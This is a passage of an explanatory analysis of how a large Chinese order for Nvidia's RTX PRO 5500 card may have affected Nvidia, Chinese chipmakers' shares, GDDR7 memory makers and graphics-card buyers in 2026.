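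- Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.9 percent to between 71 and 72 percent.
- A new US rule on foreign data centres was about to take effect.
- Licensed sales to China had stopped.

Nobody can separate the effect of the RTX PRO 5500 from all this, and it was probably negligible.

### Chinese chip shares

Chinese chip companies had more to lose from the card. On 28 September 2026, when the first reports appeared that Beijing was prepared to approve purchases, their shares fell:

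| Company | Business | Fall on 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Designs graphics cards and AI chips | 6.3% |
| Cambricon | Designs AI chips | 5.7% |
| SMIC | Makes chips for Huawei and others | 3.7% |

The falls are consistent with investors fearing competition from Nvidia. Moore Threads, whose products are the most similar to the RTX PRO 5500, fell the most. SMIC, which fell the least, is the best protected because it makes many kinds of chips and already has more demand for AI chips than it can meet. However, three share prices on one day are weak evidence, and the figures do not account for any fall in the overall market.

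News that Nvidia could not deliver should have had the opposite effect. In September ByteDance was considering buying about one million cards, which would cost $11.4 billion at the October price. An investor who expected Nvidia to supply them all would have cut much of that sum from their estimate of what Chinese chipmakers could earn. If ByteDance might get only 100,000 cards, more than $10 billion would again be available for other suppliers.

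But the October report also contained bad news for Chinese chipmakers, because it showed that their largest potential customers were willing to order three million reduced Nvidia cards. This suggests that those customers would go back to Nvidia if its supply improved. The shortage could therefore have raised shares in Cambricon or Moore Threads, while the size of the order could have lowered them. Bloomberg's November report was more clearly good for the chipmakers, because its main news was how few cards Nvidia would deliver at first.

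Both effects are limited while Chinese manufacturers are selling everything they can make. A shortage can still let them charge more, and a designer such as Cambricon may win long contracts that help it reserve factory capacity. Investors also care about profits several years ahead, when SMIC may have more capacity and competition from Nvidia would matter more.

By December investors also had to consider two developments that resulted from the new US rule rather than the RTX PRO 5500 order. The three companies planned to switch to Chinese suppliers, which should have helped Cambricon, and TSMC had suspended some Chinese orders, which may have sent business to SMIC.

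The card had its clearest effect on Tansun's shares, which rose 12 percent on the day the company announced its purchase. The contract was very large for a company of Tansun's size.

### Memory makers

Each card has 28 GDDR7 modules, so every $10 in the price of a module is worth a combined $840 million to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron across three million cards. Across 300,000 cards it is worth $84 million, which is very little for companies of their size.

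The order probably matters more for the supply of GDDR7 than for the companies' profits. With 84 gigabytes on each card, 300,000 cards would use the same amount of memory as almost 790,000 GeForce RTX 5090s, and three million cards would use the same amount as about 7.9 million. If Nvidia fills more of the Chinese orders, it may have to buy more GDDR7 at higher prices or make fewer gaming cards.

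The memory shortage began before the order. Nvidia warned investors about it in August, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*. A rise in memory makers' shares or prices in the autumn would therefore be weak evidence of an effect from the RTX PRO 5500.

### Buyers of other graphics cards

Gaming cards were also becoming more expensive before Reuters reported the order. HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) links to the site's 14 October report on price increases by AMD and Nvidia and its 18 October report that Nvidia denied it was discontinuing the RTX 5090.

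The dates don't completely rule out a connection. Nvidia knew about its customers' orders before Reuters did, and it would have needed to start production by October to deliver cards in January. Some GB202 chips that might have gone into RTX 5090s could already have been set aside for the RTX PRO 5500.

AMD's price increases suggest a broader cause. AMD doesn't use Nvidia's chip, and its Radeon RX 9000 gaming cards use the older GDDR6 memory, so a shortage of parts for the RTX PRO 5500 would not directly raise AMD's costs. A general memory shortage would affect both companies.

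Rental prices for data-centre chips were rising too. Kress told investors that some customers had renewed long-term contracts for Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and that the price of renting a B300 had risen more than 60 percent since its launch, 财联社 reports. She attributed the increases to demand for AI services, which had grown as the price per token fell. These increases came before Nvidia had delivered RTX PRO 5500s in any quantity.

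The order may affect workstation buyers outside China more directly in 2027, since they want the same card that Chinese companies have ordered by the million. The American reseller's price of $17,999 is 58 percent higher than the one Reuters reported for the Chinese orders. That is only one shop's price, and large customers usually get discounts. But if buyers outside China regularly pay that much, Nvidia's partners have a good reason to serve them before Chinese customers such as ByteDance.
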